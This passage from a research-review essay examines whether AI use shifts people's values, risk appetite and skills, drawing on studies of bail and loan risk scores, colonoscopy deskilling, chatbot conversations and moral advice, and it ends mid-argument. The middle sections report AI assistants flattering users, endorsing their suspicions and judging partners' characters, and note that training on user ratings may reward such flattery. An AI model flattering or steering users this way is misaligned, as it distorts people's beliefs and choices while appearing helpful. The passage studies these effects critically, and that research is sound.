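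*The dark side of employee-generative AI collaboration in the workplace* (Hai, Long and colleagues, 2025) identifies a different intermediate step, work alienation, which is a feeling of being disconnected from one's work. The study used daily reports from 229 employees in service industries, with 1,050 matched daily observations. Working with generative AI was associated with alienation, and alienation was associated with expediency, which means cutting corners or altering performance figures to get ahead. The link between AI and alienation was stronger for people whose jobs demanded a lot of digital skill. In this account, people do their work badly because they stop caring about it, not because their moral outlook changes.

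A diary study compares the same person on different days, so differences in honesty between people can't explain its results. Busy days could still explain them, because someone with too much to do may both turn to AI and cut corners. The cause and effect also overlap somewhat. One of Hai and colleagues' examples of expediency is a marketing team that posts AI-written text with little editing, which is both a use of AI and a shortcut.

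If the daily pattern is real, it looks more like a temporary effect than value drift. An employee who cuts corners only on days when AI does much of her work has kept her standards. Repeated days of alienation might eventually weaken those standards, but participants contributed fewer than five matched days each on average, too few to detect such a change.

The influence could also run the other way, from people's morals to their use of AI. *Moral Disengagement and Unethical Generative AI Use as the Chain Mediators* links antagonistic personality to moral disengagement, then to unethical uses of generative AI, and finally to problematic use in general. This is also a mediation analysis, so it can't prove the direction of influence any better than the others can. It is a problem for the whole approach that one team can model AI use as a cause of bad conduct, another can model a bad attitude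 as a cause of AI use, and both can find that their data fit.

Misconduct with AI does not necessarily mean that a person's standards have changed. In *Motivational and psychological variables related to unethical uses of artificial intelligence*, a survey about uses such as undeclared AI in coursework and AI-written dating profiles, people who were better at recognising unethical uses engaged in them more often. The researchers conclude that these people know what they are doing, though heavy users may also just know more about all kinds of AI. Either way, when a student breaks a rule she can state correctly, it does not mean she has come to think the rule is wrong.

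### What people ask Claude to judge

Surveys depend on what people are willing to admit. Sharma and colleagues instead analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the researchers work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Software classified and summarised the conversations so that nobody had to read them without permission.

They explain their three kinds of distortion with the example of a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI could distort her beliefs by convincing her that the forest is only scrubland. It could distort her value judgment by pressing her, without her noticing, to put economic needs above the environment when she doesn't think that's right. It could distort her action if she lets it write her public comment and the comment doesn't express her view. Her beliefs and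 values would be intact, but she would have acted against them.

The classifier, a Claude model, rated each conversation's potential for each distortion from none to severe. For value judgments, the potential was mild if the user sometimes asked for the AI's opinion but kept her own authority, moderate if she regularly made requests such as "tell me if I'm a good person", and severe if she systematically left moral judgment to the AI.

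Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Sharma and colleagues point out that at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

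Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use. The low rate for software development may not apply to operators, whose work may look technical but also involves judgments about people, such as whether to refuse a loan or approve a strike.

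In conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted value judgments, the AI most often judged someone's character, for example by calling a partner "toxic" or "manipulative". Users nearly always asked for these judgments and rarely disputed them. These conversations usually stayed at the same level throughout, while conversations that distorted beliefs tended to escalate as users built new suspicions on ones the AI had just confirmed.

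All these figures concern what a conversation could do to a person. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual effects, such as regret at sending a message the AI wrote. They found apparent cases of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but detected no cases of distorted value judgments in the main sample.

That last result is weak evidence against value drift. The method could count a distorted value judgment only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation. Users who regret acting against their values still hold those values, whereas users whose values had shifted to match the AI's would have nothing to regret. The method is therefore most likely to miss the people who have changed most. It also examined each conversation separately, so it could not apply the persistence test or the carry-over test.

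The ratings are imprecise too. More than 95% of the classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would also be within one level in all but the severe cases.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose, particularly from about June 2025. It rose even within the riskiest subjects, so a change in what people discussed doesn't fully explain the increase. Other possible explanations are a change in who leaves ratings and a greater willingness among users to confide in a chatbot.

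Users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average, which fits the preference for flattery in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. They also rated conversations above average when they appeared to have adopted false beliefs. They gave ratings well below average when they seemed to have acted or made value judgments against their own values, probably because they often expressed regret in those conversations. People seem able to notice, at least some of the time, that a message they sent "wasn't me", but not that a belief they have adopted is false.

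Both teams worry that companies will make their models more flattering by training them on such ratings. Cheng and colleagues think this has probably happened already. Sharma and colleagues tested part of the idea with a preference model, which scores possible replies during training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite harmful deference and had Claude produce 32 replies to each. Selecting the replies that the preference model scored highest barely changed the rate of replies that encouraged deference. But that model was trained to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, and a company that optimised for thumbs up alone might get a worse result.

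### When people resist

People take less moral direction from AI supervisors than from human ones. In the experiments reported in *Employees adhere more to unethical instructions from human than AI supervisors*, participants were less likely to follow an unethical instruction when it came from an AI, partly because they saw the AI as having less of a mind. This included a study with real incentives. Xu, Zhao and Yu (2025), in *Employees adhere less to advice on moral behavior from artificial intelligence supervisors*, ran six experiments with 1,642 people and found that participants also followed good moral advice less when it came from an AI supervisor, because they worried less about what the AI would think of them.

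These results are compatible with flattery having a strong influence on people. A supervisor's orders have to overcome people's own wishes, while flattery supports what they already want to believe. Operators may therefore be at little risk from software instructions to do wrong, but at much greater risk from software output assuring them that they have done nothing wrong.

An AI that argues as an equal may not change many minds either. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2026), 217 students decided whether a self-driving car facing an unavoidable crash should be programmed to sacrifice its passenger, hit ten pedestrians, or choose between the two at random. Each student decided alone, discussed the problem for ten minutes in a group of three, and decided alone again. In two-thirds of the groups, one member was secretly a GPT-5 chatbot, which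 acted either as a supportive teammate or as a contrarian. Only about a quarter of the students who talked to it recognised it as an AI.

After the discussion, 20.5% of students changed their decision, and their first choice was the best predictor of whether they would. Those who had chosen to save the pedestrians seldom changed their minds, while those who had chosen randomness often did. Having an AI in the group made no significant difference. The supportive chatbot did raise the share of students' claims that came with reasons or qualifications, from 76% to 86%.

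This is mild evidence that moral views are stable, but the experiment could have missed a considerable effect because only about 40 students changed their minds in all. Jin and colleagues' model put the chance of changing one's mind at 30% with the contrarian chatbot and 17% with no AI. The chatbots also didn't argue for one particular answer. A contrarian that argues with everyone might push some students one way and some the other, unlike software that favors the same side every day.

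When people choose an adviser in advance, they don't always want one that agrees with them. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 people and then showed them eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers. In one dilemma, a parent must choose between a promotion and more time with the children. For a participant who put family first, one adviser recommended family time for the children's sake. A second recommended it because turning down this job would leave the parent free for a bigger offer. The third recommended the promotion because the money would help care for the family.

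Participants most often wanted to ask the adviser that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite decision. They chose it 40% of the time, compared with about 32% for the one that matched both their reasons and the decision their values favoured. This seems to contradict the preference for flattery, but the dilemmas were hypothetical and didn't involve anyone's past conduct, and it is easier to welcome disagreement about a choice one hasn't made yet. Preferences shifted towards the fully matching adviser when participants considered using an adviser for new tasks. The share who wanted no adviser rose from 12% when they would consult it to 38% when it would act on their behalf.

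The adviser that shared people's reasons was popular, which also shows how an AI could change what someone does without changing her values. A parent who takes the promotion on its advice still puts her family first, but has changed her mind about how best to look after them. An assistant that knew an officer's values could similarly persuade her to accept a doubtful strike by arguing that it would save more civilians than it would kill. She would need to check that argument as carefully as the target, because it would feel like her own.

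Park and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI moral advice influenced people's judgments even though the advice was inconsistent. They also cite work in which a writing assistant's suggestions, which don't look like advice, affected the opinions people expressed, although the writers had the final say over the text. People may not hold the opinions they express this way, since accepting a suggested sentence takes less effort than writing an objection. An officer who lets software draft her reasons for approving strikes may sign reasons she doesn't believe, or she may come to believe them. Her employer could find out which by asking her a month later to explain, without the software, why she would approve or refuse a new case.

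## Does AI advice change how much risk people accept?

AI advice can lead people to accept more or less risk, depending on the setting, without changing their view of right and wrong. In one experiment, risk scores led people to refuse loans they would otherwise have granted. In another, a robot's encouragement led students to gamble more. Israeli personnel approved fewer strikes when the advice came from software than when it came from an analyst, especially if many civilians might die.

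A bail judge's decision shows how the amount of risk people accept can change. Suppose a judge thinks there is a chance *q* that a defendant will skip his trial or be arrested again if she releases him. She gives weight *L* to that harm and weight *D* to the harm of jailing someone before trial. She detains him when *qL* > *D*, or *q* > *D*/*L*. If *D* = 4 and *L* = 10, her threshold is 40%.

A risk score may lower her estimate, *q*, from 45% to 35%. She then releases a man she would have detained, but her risk appetite, the chance of harm she accepts for a given gain, hasn't changed. The score may also change her risk appetite by making her weigh the harm more heavily. If *L* rises to 12.5, her threshold drops to 32%, and she detains him even though she now thinks he is safer.

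The score may also make a judge more confident in her estimate. Two judges who both put the risk at 35% should make the same decision under the formula, even if one has skimmed the file and the other has a well-tested score. But the first may detain the man as a precaution, while the second releases him without hesitating. The second judge may do so because she is more confident in the estimate, even if she is no more willing to accept risk.

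### Separating the estimate from the weight

Court records contain judges' decisions but not their estimates of the risk, so it is hard to separate these explanations using records alone. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, avoided this problem by running an experiment with 2,140 Americans recruited online. About half played bail judges. The rest played officials who approve government home-improvement loans for people who can't get affordable loans from a bank. Both jobs require weighing risk against another aim.

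Green and Chen built one risk score from records of 47,141 released defendants and another from records of 45,218 loans. The scores were percentages and came with no suggested decision. Some participants saw them and others didn't. Within each group, about a quarter of participants estimated the risk posed by 40 people, and the rest made yes-or-no decisions about 30 people.

It would have been simpler to ask everyone for both, but a person who has just estimated a risk is already thinking about risk, and that could have hidden the effect the researchers were looking for. Instead, they took the average estimate for each defendant or applicant as a stand-in for what the deciders believed. They did this separately for people who saw the score and people who didn't, and then fitted a curve to each group's decisions:

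ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *a* + *bR*

*P* is the chance that a participant detains the defendant or rejects the loan, and *R* is the perceived risk, in units of ten percentage points. A score that changes only people's estimates of risk moves them along the curve, while one that changes how they weigh risk moves the curve itself. A higher *a* means people are harsher at every level of risk, and a higher *b* means each increase in risk weighs more in their decisions.

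The curve moved in both settings, in different ways. The table gives the fitted chance of detention or rejection.

| Perceived risk | Detained, no score | Detained, score shown | Loan rejected, no score | Loan rejected, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.6% | 4.7% | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| 30% | 28.1% | 21.8% | 8.7% | 18.8% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 61.1% | 23.9% | 45.8% |
| 70% | 81.0% | 89.8% | 50.8% | 75.3% |

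With loans, participants who saw the score were more cautious at every level of risk. They treated an applicant with a 30% risk of default about as harshly as the others treated one with a 45% risk. The score also lowered participants' average estimate of the risk from 38.5% to 24.3%, closer to the 15.3% of these borrowers who actually defaulted. If their appetite for risk had stayed the same, they would have approved more loans. But participants rejected 23.1% of applications with the score and 22.1% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

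Green and Chen simulated decisions on 4,231 other applicants to measure the effect of the extra caution. Without the score, the simulated officials rejected 22.2%. If the score had changed only their estimates, they would have rejected 14.9%, but with the extra caution they rejected 23.2%, or 83 more people per 1,000 applicants.

With the bail score, people detained fewer defendants who seemed low-risk and more who seemed high-risk, but they did not become more cautious overall. The perceived risk at which detention became more likely than release barely moved, from about 46% to about 45%. In the simulation, the new weighting reduced detention by 4.9 percentage points for white defendants and 3.0 points for Black defendants, so the gap between them grew from 5.6 to 7.5 points.

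### Did risk appetite really change?

Greater confidence might explain the bail result, but it explains the loan result poorly. People who trust their estimates more should be more lenient with low-risk defendants and harsher with high-risk ones. But as Green and Chen point out, becoming surer that an applicant poses no risk gives people little reason to reject him more often. Participants who saw a score also reported no more confidence than those who didn't.

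The use of averages could also explain the bail result. Estimates of the same person's risk varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 22 points. When people disagree that much, the average estimate is a poor guide to what any one decision-maker believes, so decisions will seem only loosely connected to risk. A score gives everyone the same starting number, so the average may become a better guide and the connection may look stronger, even if nobody weighs risk any differently.

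This wouldn't make people harsher at every level of risk, so the loan result is stronger evidence of a change in risk appetite. But participants may have judged applicants against one another. Someone who rejects roughly the riskiest fifth of the people she sees will still reject a fifth after a score lowers all her risk estimates. She would look more risk-averse by Green and Chen's method, though she never had a fixed limit on risk. A study that showed each participant a single applicant could rule out this explanation.

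The deciders also had less reason than the predictors to study the score, because only the predictors could earn a bonus for accuracy. If the deciders paid it less attention, their estimates of risk may have fallen by less than 14 points. Green and Chen reply that nearly half of the applicants whose estimated risk fell were rejected more often when the score was shown, and that a score is unlikely to push predictors and deciders in opposite directions. This reply is weaker than it looks, because each applicant received only about 40 decisions with the score and 40 without it, so chance alone would have raised many of the rejection rates. Still, if the deciders paid the score even some attention, they should have rejected fewer people, and they didn't. Some of the extra caution is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

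If participants did become more cautious, they didn't notice. Afterwards, they divided 100 points among the aims a loan official should consider. Those who had seen the score gave 39 points to the applicant's likelihood of repaying, and the others gave it 41, which is no real difference. The score gave a percentage for the chance of default but no figure for how much a repaired roof would help a family, so it may have drawn attention to one aim at the expense of the others. In the experiments on flattery, the chatbot's replies may have narrowed people's attention in a similar way.

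The experiment took about 19 minutes, and participants made no further decisions without the score afterward. It is evidence about how people weigh risk while they can see a score, so it can't show value drift. The participants also weren't judges or loan officials. In an earlier experiment that Green and Chen describe, 340 judges made mock sentencing decisions, and a risk score made them more likely to jail a poor defendant and less likely to jail a better-off one. That study did not measure the judges' own estimates of risk, so it can't show whether the score changed those estimates or how much weight the judges gave them.

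### Judges who received risk scores

A policy change in Kentucky comes close to separating the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the risk estimate behind it. Judges there already had risk scores when, in June 2011, the state added a recommendation not to require money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants. Albright reasons that if recommendations worked only by informing judges about risk, this one should have changed nothing, but lenient decisions for these defendants rose by 10 to 15 percentage points. The March 2024 version of the study reports a relative increase of about 50%, both across this group and in cases near the cut-off.

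The judges accepted more risk, but they may have cared as much about crime as before, since on Albright's account the legislature would now share the blame for a mistake. Judges who dealt with more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, and Albright thinks this may be because the recommendation gave them less political cover. The recommendation may also have persuaded some judges to give more weight to defendants' liberty. That would be a real change in risk appetite, but the records would not distinguish it from a response to shared blame.

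A 2018 study by law professor Megan Stevenson, reported by The Intercept (2020), found that the rate of release without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory. By the start of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said. If using the tool for several years had made the judges permanently more lenient, the increase should have held or grown. Changes in who the judges or defendants were could also have contributed to the reversal.

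Virginia's judges also seem to have used their tool less over time. The state introduced risk scores at sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared offenders just on either side of the cut-off for being recommended an alternative to jail or prison. Those who narrowly qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated and received sentences about 23% shorter. Across all nonviolent offenders, however, the imprisonment rate did not change, because judges were harsher with high scorers and more lenient with low scorers. The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), found no detectable gain in public safety.

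The judges kept at least one value that conflicted with the scores. The tool rated young people as riskier because they reoffend more often, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. Simulations suggested that if judges had always followed the tool, young defendants' chance of imprisonment would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants. It actually rose by 4 points, apparently because the judges were still reluctant to imprison young people.

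Virginia designed the tool to allow longer sentences for sex offenders with high scores, and those offenders did get them. But sentences for sex offenders as a whole became shorter and fewer went to prison, the opposite of what the state intended. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges from political blame for leniency. Judges told them that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than jailing someone who wouldn't have. Alternatively, the scores may have convinced judges that these offenders were less dangerous than they had thought, but the tool only ranked offenders and gave no probability of reoffending.

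A randomised trial can show more clearly how advice affects single decisions. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a trial in which a judge received risk scores and a recommendation in randomly selected cases. The trial is less suited to detecting a lasting change, because the same judge decides the cases with and without scores. If the scores had gradually made her more afraid of risk, she would be harsher in both, and the comparison would not show the change. Detecting it would require a second group of judges who had never used the tool.

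### A robot that urged people on

Court tools inform or recommend, but an AI can also urge people repeatedly. In *The Robot Made Me Do It* (2021), Hanoch, Arvizzigno and colleagues had 180 psychology students, most of them women, play a computer game with 30 balloons. Each press of the space bar inflated a balloon slightly and added a penny to a temporary bank. Students could collect the money at any time but lost it if the balloon burst first.

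One group played alone, and a second played beside a humanoid robot that gave the instructions and then stayed silent. In the third group, the robot urged players on with remarks such as "Why did you stop pumping?" whenever they burst a balloon or stopped before 50 pumps. The silent robot made little difference, but the typical student in the third group pumped about 1.2 times as much as the typical student in either other group and burst about 1.4 times as many balloons.

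The encouraged students also earned 16 to 20% more. The mathematics of the game explains how they could burst more balloons and still come out ahead. A balloon was equally likely to burst at any pump from the first to the 128th, so a player who always plans to stop after *n* pumps earns on average

*n*(128 − *n*) / 128 pence per balloon

Expected earnings are highest at 64 pumps. Stopping at 30 pumps earns about 23 pence on average, and stopping at 50 earns about 30 pence. The students who played without encouragement were evidently too cautious to maximise their earnings, so the robot's encouragement was sound advice.

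That makes it hard to say why students with the encouraging robot pumped more. Its remarks may have raised their estimate of how much air the balloons could hold. They may also have wanted the robot to stop complaining, or become less bothered by losses. Students who played alone typically pumped 19% less after a burst, while those with the encouraging robot did not cut back. Hanoch and colleagues suggest that the encouragement outweighed what students had learned from experience. But students with the silent robot did not reliably cut back either, and they pumped about as little overall as those who played alone.

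The experiment did not compare the robot with a person, who might have had as much influence or more by saying the same things. The stakes were pennies, the experiment lasted a single session, and Hanoch and colleagues leave open whether a robot could affect people's willingness to take ethical risks. An officer whose software asked why she had rejected a target would face similar pressure, but the extra risk would fall on someone else.

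### Giving up a sure dollar

People may also accept a different amount of risk because they think an AI can predict what they will do. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested this with a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. Box A always held $1, and Box B held either $3 or nothing. Participants could take both boxes or only Box B. They were told that an AI had already predicted their choice and had put $3 in Box B only if it predicted they would take Box B alone.

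The boxes' contents were already fixed, so taking both always paid a dollar more than taking only Box B. Even so, in the larger of two experiments, 42 to 45% of participants took only Box B when told that an AI had filled it, compared with 15% when a random device had. The AI was fictitious, and participants received no information about its accuracy.

Naito and Shirado think the supposed prediction changed how people reasoned, not what they preferred. On their account, some participants treated their own choice as evidence of what the AI had predicted, so they expected $3 if they took one box and only the guaranteed $1 if they took two. If the AI's accuracy is *a*, this reasoning gives an expected 3*a* dollars for one box and 1 + 3(1 − *a*) for two, so one box is better only if *a* is above two-thirds. Participants thought on average that the AI was right about 62% of the time, and those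 who took one box did not rate it as clearly more accurate than those who took two. At 62%, taking both boxes is worth about 28 cents more, even by this reasoning.

So some of them probably weren't calculating in this way. Taking one box also means giving up a sure dollar for a gamble, and people who liked taking risks did it more often. The AI may have made the gamble look different, and people already willing to gamble may have been quicker to accept it, so this doesn't show that the AI increased anyone's appetite for risk.

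Predictions from human experts also have this effect. In written scenarios about a job interview, a phone coupon and freelance work, 27% of choices followed this pattern when an AI had made a prediction, compared with 37% when a human expert had made one and 11% when there was no prediction. In another experiment, one group played five rounds against an AI that always predicted they would take both boxes. In the last round, 31% still took only one box and earned nothing. An operator who believes her software can predict her decisions might similarly give up options that are still open to her.

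### Forecasts that sound too certain

Advice can encourage risk by making the future seem more predictable than it is. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) asked language models to forecast share prices from past returns. The models were too optimistic, and their forecast ranges were too narrow.

Suppose a fund manager refuses any investment with more than a 5% chance of losing at least a tenth of its value. She expects a share to return 2%, and the true standard deviation of its return is 8 points. If returns follow a bell curve, the chance of a loss that large is 6.7%, so she should refuse. If a chatbot leads her to believe the standard deviation is 6 points, the chance appears to be 2.3%, and she buys. Her limit is still 5%, but she has unknowingly exceeded it. The study measured the models' forecasts, not what investors did with them,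 so it shows only that the advice could mislead people in this way. A manager who distrusts chatbots might assume a larger standard deviation than the chatbot suggests.

### When a safer tool leads to bolder use

Even accurate advice can lead people to take more chances. Risk compensation is the idea that people take back part of a safety gain by behaving more boldly, as when a driver with better brakes drives faster. For an operator, the share she takes back is

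1 − (actual fall in harm / fall expected if her behaviour stayed the same)

Suppose the officer approves 100 strikes a month, and four hit the wrong people. Better software halves the error rate, so she should expect two such errors. But the software also makes her 96% sure of 50 harder targets that she would previously have been only 90% sure of and refused. That is above the 95.2% threshold from the first section, so she approves them, and on average two of those strikes hit the wrong people. This brings the monthly total back to four, which cancels the safety gain from the software.

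Her willingness to accept risk didn't change. She applied the same threshold to better information and hit 50 more targets without making more mistakes than before, though the people living near the targets are no safer. An employer who saw only the rise in strikes might wrongly conclude that the software had made her reckless.

A war game could distinguish compensation from a change in risk appetite. Officers would play the same scenario with or without an AI adviser, while a separate group estimated the odds in each situation, as Green and Chen's predictors did. If the assisted players attacked more often but at the same estimated odds, they would be compensating. If they attacked at worse odds, their risk appetite would have grown, though the cause might be the feeling of commanding a powerful system rather than the advice. A third group of players could use an adviser that the researchers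 falsely described as improved, to test whether believing the tool is safer is enough to make people bolder.

People don't always respond to a safety gain by taking more risk. When the loan score made lending look much safer, participants approved no more loans than before, but they had nothing to gain personally from approving one. An officer whose commander counts targets can gain from another strike, so she may be more likely to use better software to strike more often than to make fewer mistakes.

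## Does judgment weaken after long reliance on AI?

An officer who relies on software for a long time may get worse at reading footage, even if she cares as much as ever about the people in it and accepts no more risk than before.

### How dependence builds

Deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of use, can reinforce itself. An officer who leaves more of the looking to the software gets less practice, so her visual judgment gets worse and she needs the software more. She also becomes less able to tell when it is wrong, so she sees less reason to go back to looking for herself.

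Each step of this can be reasonable. In the earlier example of a disagreement, she reads 80% of cases correctly and the software reads 98% correctly. She disagrees with it in about 21 cases out of 100, and is right in about one in 13 of those disagreements. If her accuracy slips to 65%, she disagrees in about 36 cases out of 100 and is right in only one in 27. She has good reason to stop objecting, but if she does, nobody catches the two cases in every 100 that the software gets wrong.

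Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, suggest that expectations also keep people relying on AI. People who are used to AI finishing a task in seconds may find it more of an effort to do alone, and so turn to the AI again.

Three randomised experiments tested the early part of this cycle. One group worked through fraction problems or reading questions with GPT-5 in a sidebar. GPT-5 already had the answers to the fraction problems, and a participant could get one by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The difference between the groups on those problems is Wang and Baiocchi's skilling effect.

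| Task | Solved after losing AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped after losing AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, 305 people | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions with a pretest, 585 people | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading, 168 people | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The gap measured in the first experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants who had AI could reach three by copying its answers. In the second experiment, everyone first took a short test without AI, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

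People who had used AI gave up more often, and in the second experiment they also solved fewer of the problems they attempted (about 79%, compared with 83% for the others). The others had just done 11 more problems by themselves and may have warmed up, so the gap doesn't show that the AI users had lost a skill. The 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers did worst, but they had chosen to use it that way and may have been less motivated from the start. The researchers tested everyone immediately, so the effect might have disappeared by the next day.

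### Polish doctors on days without AI

The best-known evidence about experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish clinics that began using such a tool in late 2021. As part of a trial, the tool switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others.

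In roughly the three months before the AI arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies, or 28.4%. In the three months after, they did so in 145 of the 648 colonoscopies they performed without AI, or 22.4%. At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience. Detection fell at all four clinics, and the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

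Patients in the second period of the study may have had fewer adenomas than those in the first, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients.

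Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before they had any AI. A drop in the number of adenomas would explain both results more simply than doctors becoming so inattentive that the software couldn't make up for it, though that is also possible. Detection fell most at the clinics that had started with the highest rates, so some of the decline may also have been regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

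Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in a few months for reasons unrelated to AI. That is plausible, but by the same reasoning, AI is unlikely to have erased decades of skill that quickly. If AI did cause the decline, the doctors had more likely stopped searching as hard. The researchers cite an eye-tracking experiment in which people moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they used AI.

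Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, suggest that doctors may have redirected their effort rather than simply lost ability. They call this skill reallocation. A doctor who trusts the software to spot polyps may spend more time exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. Van de Sande and colleagues think this shift becomes unsafe only if a hospital fails to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is off or wrong. In their reply, the Polish researchers describe their study as hypothesis-generating.

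### Later studies found no lasting decline

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. Mori also worked on the Polish study. This time the researchers measured the share of examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Among less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards, though there was no clear change from the starting rate once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

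The study could have missed a moderate loss of skill among the experienced doctors, because its margin of error allows for a drop in their detection rate to about 23%. The AI also didn't improve these doctors' detection while they had it, so they may have paid it little attention and never relied on it much. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and ordinary improvement over the months could have hidden some loss of skill.

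Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. The Polish decline could therefore fade once doctors stop using the tool. This explanation fits less well with a Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), which followed doctors for three years at a centre where half the examination rooms had AI. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. But ordinary learning over three years could have offset a loss. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, notes that it covered a single centre and that the research team included developers of the AI.

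Even if relying on AI makes doctors worse at working without it, patients may still benefit while it is in use. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a US study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in which AI increased adenoma detection among doctors of every skill level. The risk is greatest when the software fails or misses something the doctor would once have seen.

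### Overrating the work and doubting oneself

An officer may not notice that her skill has faded if she judges herself by the work she does with AI. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used AI to solve 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test. According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), the participants scored about 3 points above a benchmark for performance without AI, but overestimated their scores by about 4 points.

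People often overrate themselves without AI too, so those 4 points weren't necessarily caused by AI. It is more telling that the usual pattern, in which the weakest performers overestimate themselves most, became much fainter or disappeared with AI. HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a summary of the published research, reports that all of the roughly 500 people in two experiments overestimated how well they had done, including the good solvers. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) suggests this happens because a quick, fluent answer removes the feeling of difficulty that normally prompts people to check.

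AI can also make people less confident about working alone. Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* describes an experiment in which Yidan Yin and colleagues randomly assigned about 270 professionals in human resources, communications and management to write a work document on their own, develop it with an AI, or copy and paste the AI's answer. Everyone then wrote a second document without AI.

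After the first task, people who had copied felt nearly 20% less ownership of the result than those who had written by hand. They were also nearly 10% less confident that they could do such work without AI, and found it nearly 10% less meaningful. Their confidence and sense of meaning were still lower after they wrote the second document themselves. They had enjoyed copying, but were 21% less satisfied with their second document than people who had written both by hand. People who had worked with the AI on their own ideas felt much the same as those who had used no AI for the first task.

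The experiment took 20 to 30 minutes, which is too short to support Penn State's suggestion that the losses cannot be easily undone. The results are also ratings of people's feelings, so they can't show whether copying made anyone a worse writer. But because participants were randomly assigned, copying probably did cause the loss of confidence. The Star's *Office workers who rely on AI jeopardise self-belief and originality* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a survey of 1,923 people in Canada and the US, though there it could equally be that less confident people rely on AI more.

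Lu, Zhao and Zheng (2026), in *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship*, reviewed 112 studies and concluded that AI may raise entrepreneurs' confidence in their abilities and also make them overconfident. Yin asked people how well they could work without AI, while an entrepreneur normally expects to keep using it, so the two results may not conflict. An officer could overrate the decisions she makes with her software and underrate those she could make alone, and both mistakes would give her a reason to keep using it.

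### Is conscience a skill?

The philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that people can lose moral abilities in much the same way as craft workers lost theirs when machines took over their work. Her examples include automated weapons and robots that provide care. She works in virtue ethics, a tradition that, as she explains in Tech Ethics Lab's *Dr. Shannon Vallor Explains ‘Virtue Ethics and Technomoral Futures’ on Lab Podcast*, holds that people's actions and habits shape their moral character. New technologies change those habits. Brian Patrick Green, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, applies her idea to AI that makes decisions for people. The argument runs roughly as follows:

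1. People learn moral judgment through practice.
2. Without practice, an ability weakens or never develops.
3. When AI makes moral decisions for people, they get less practice.
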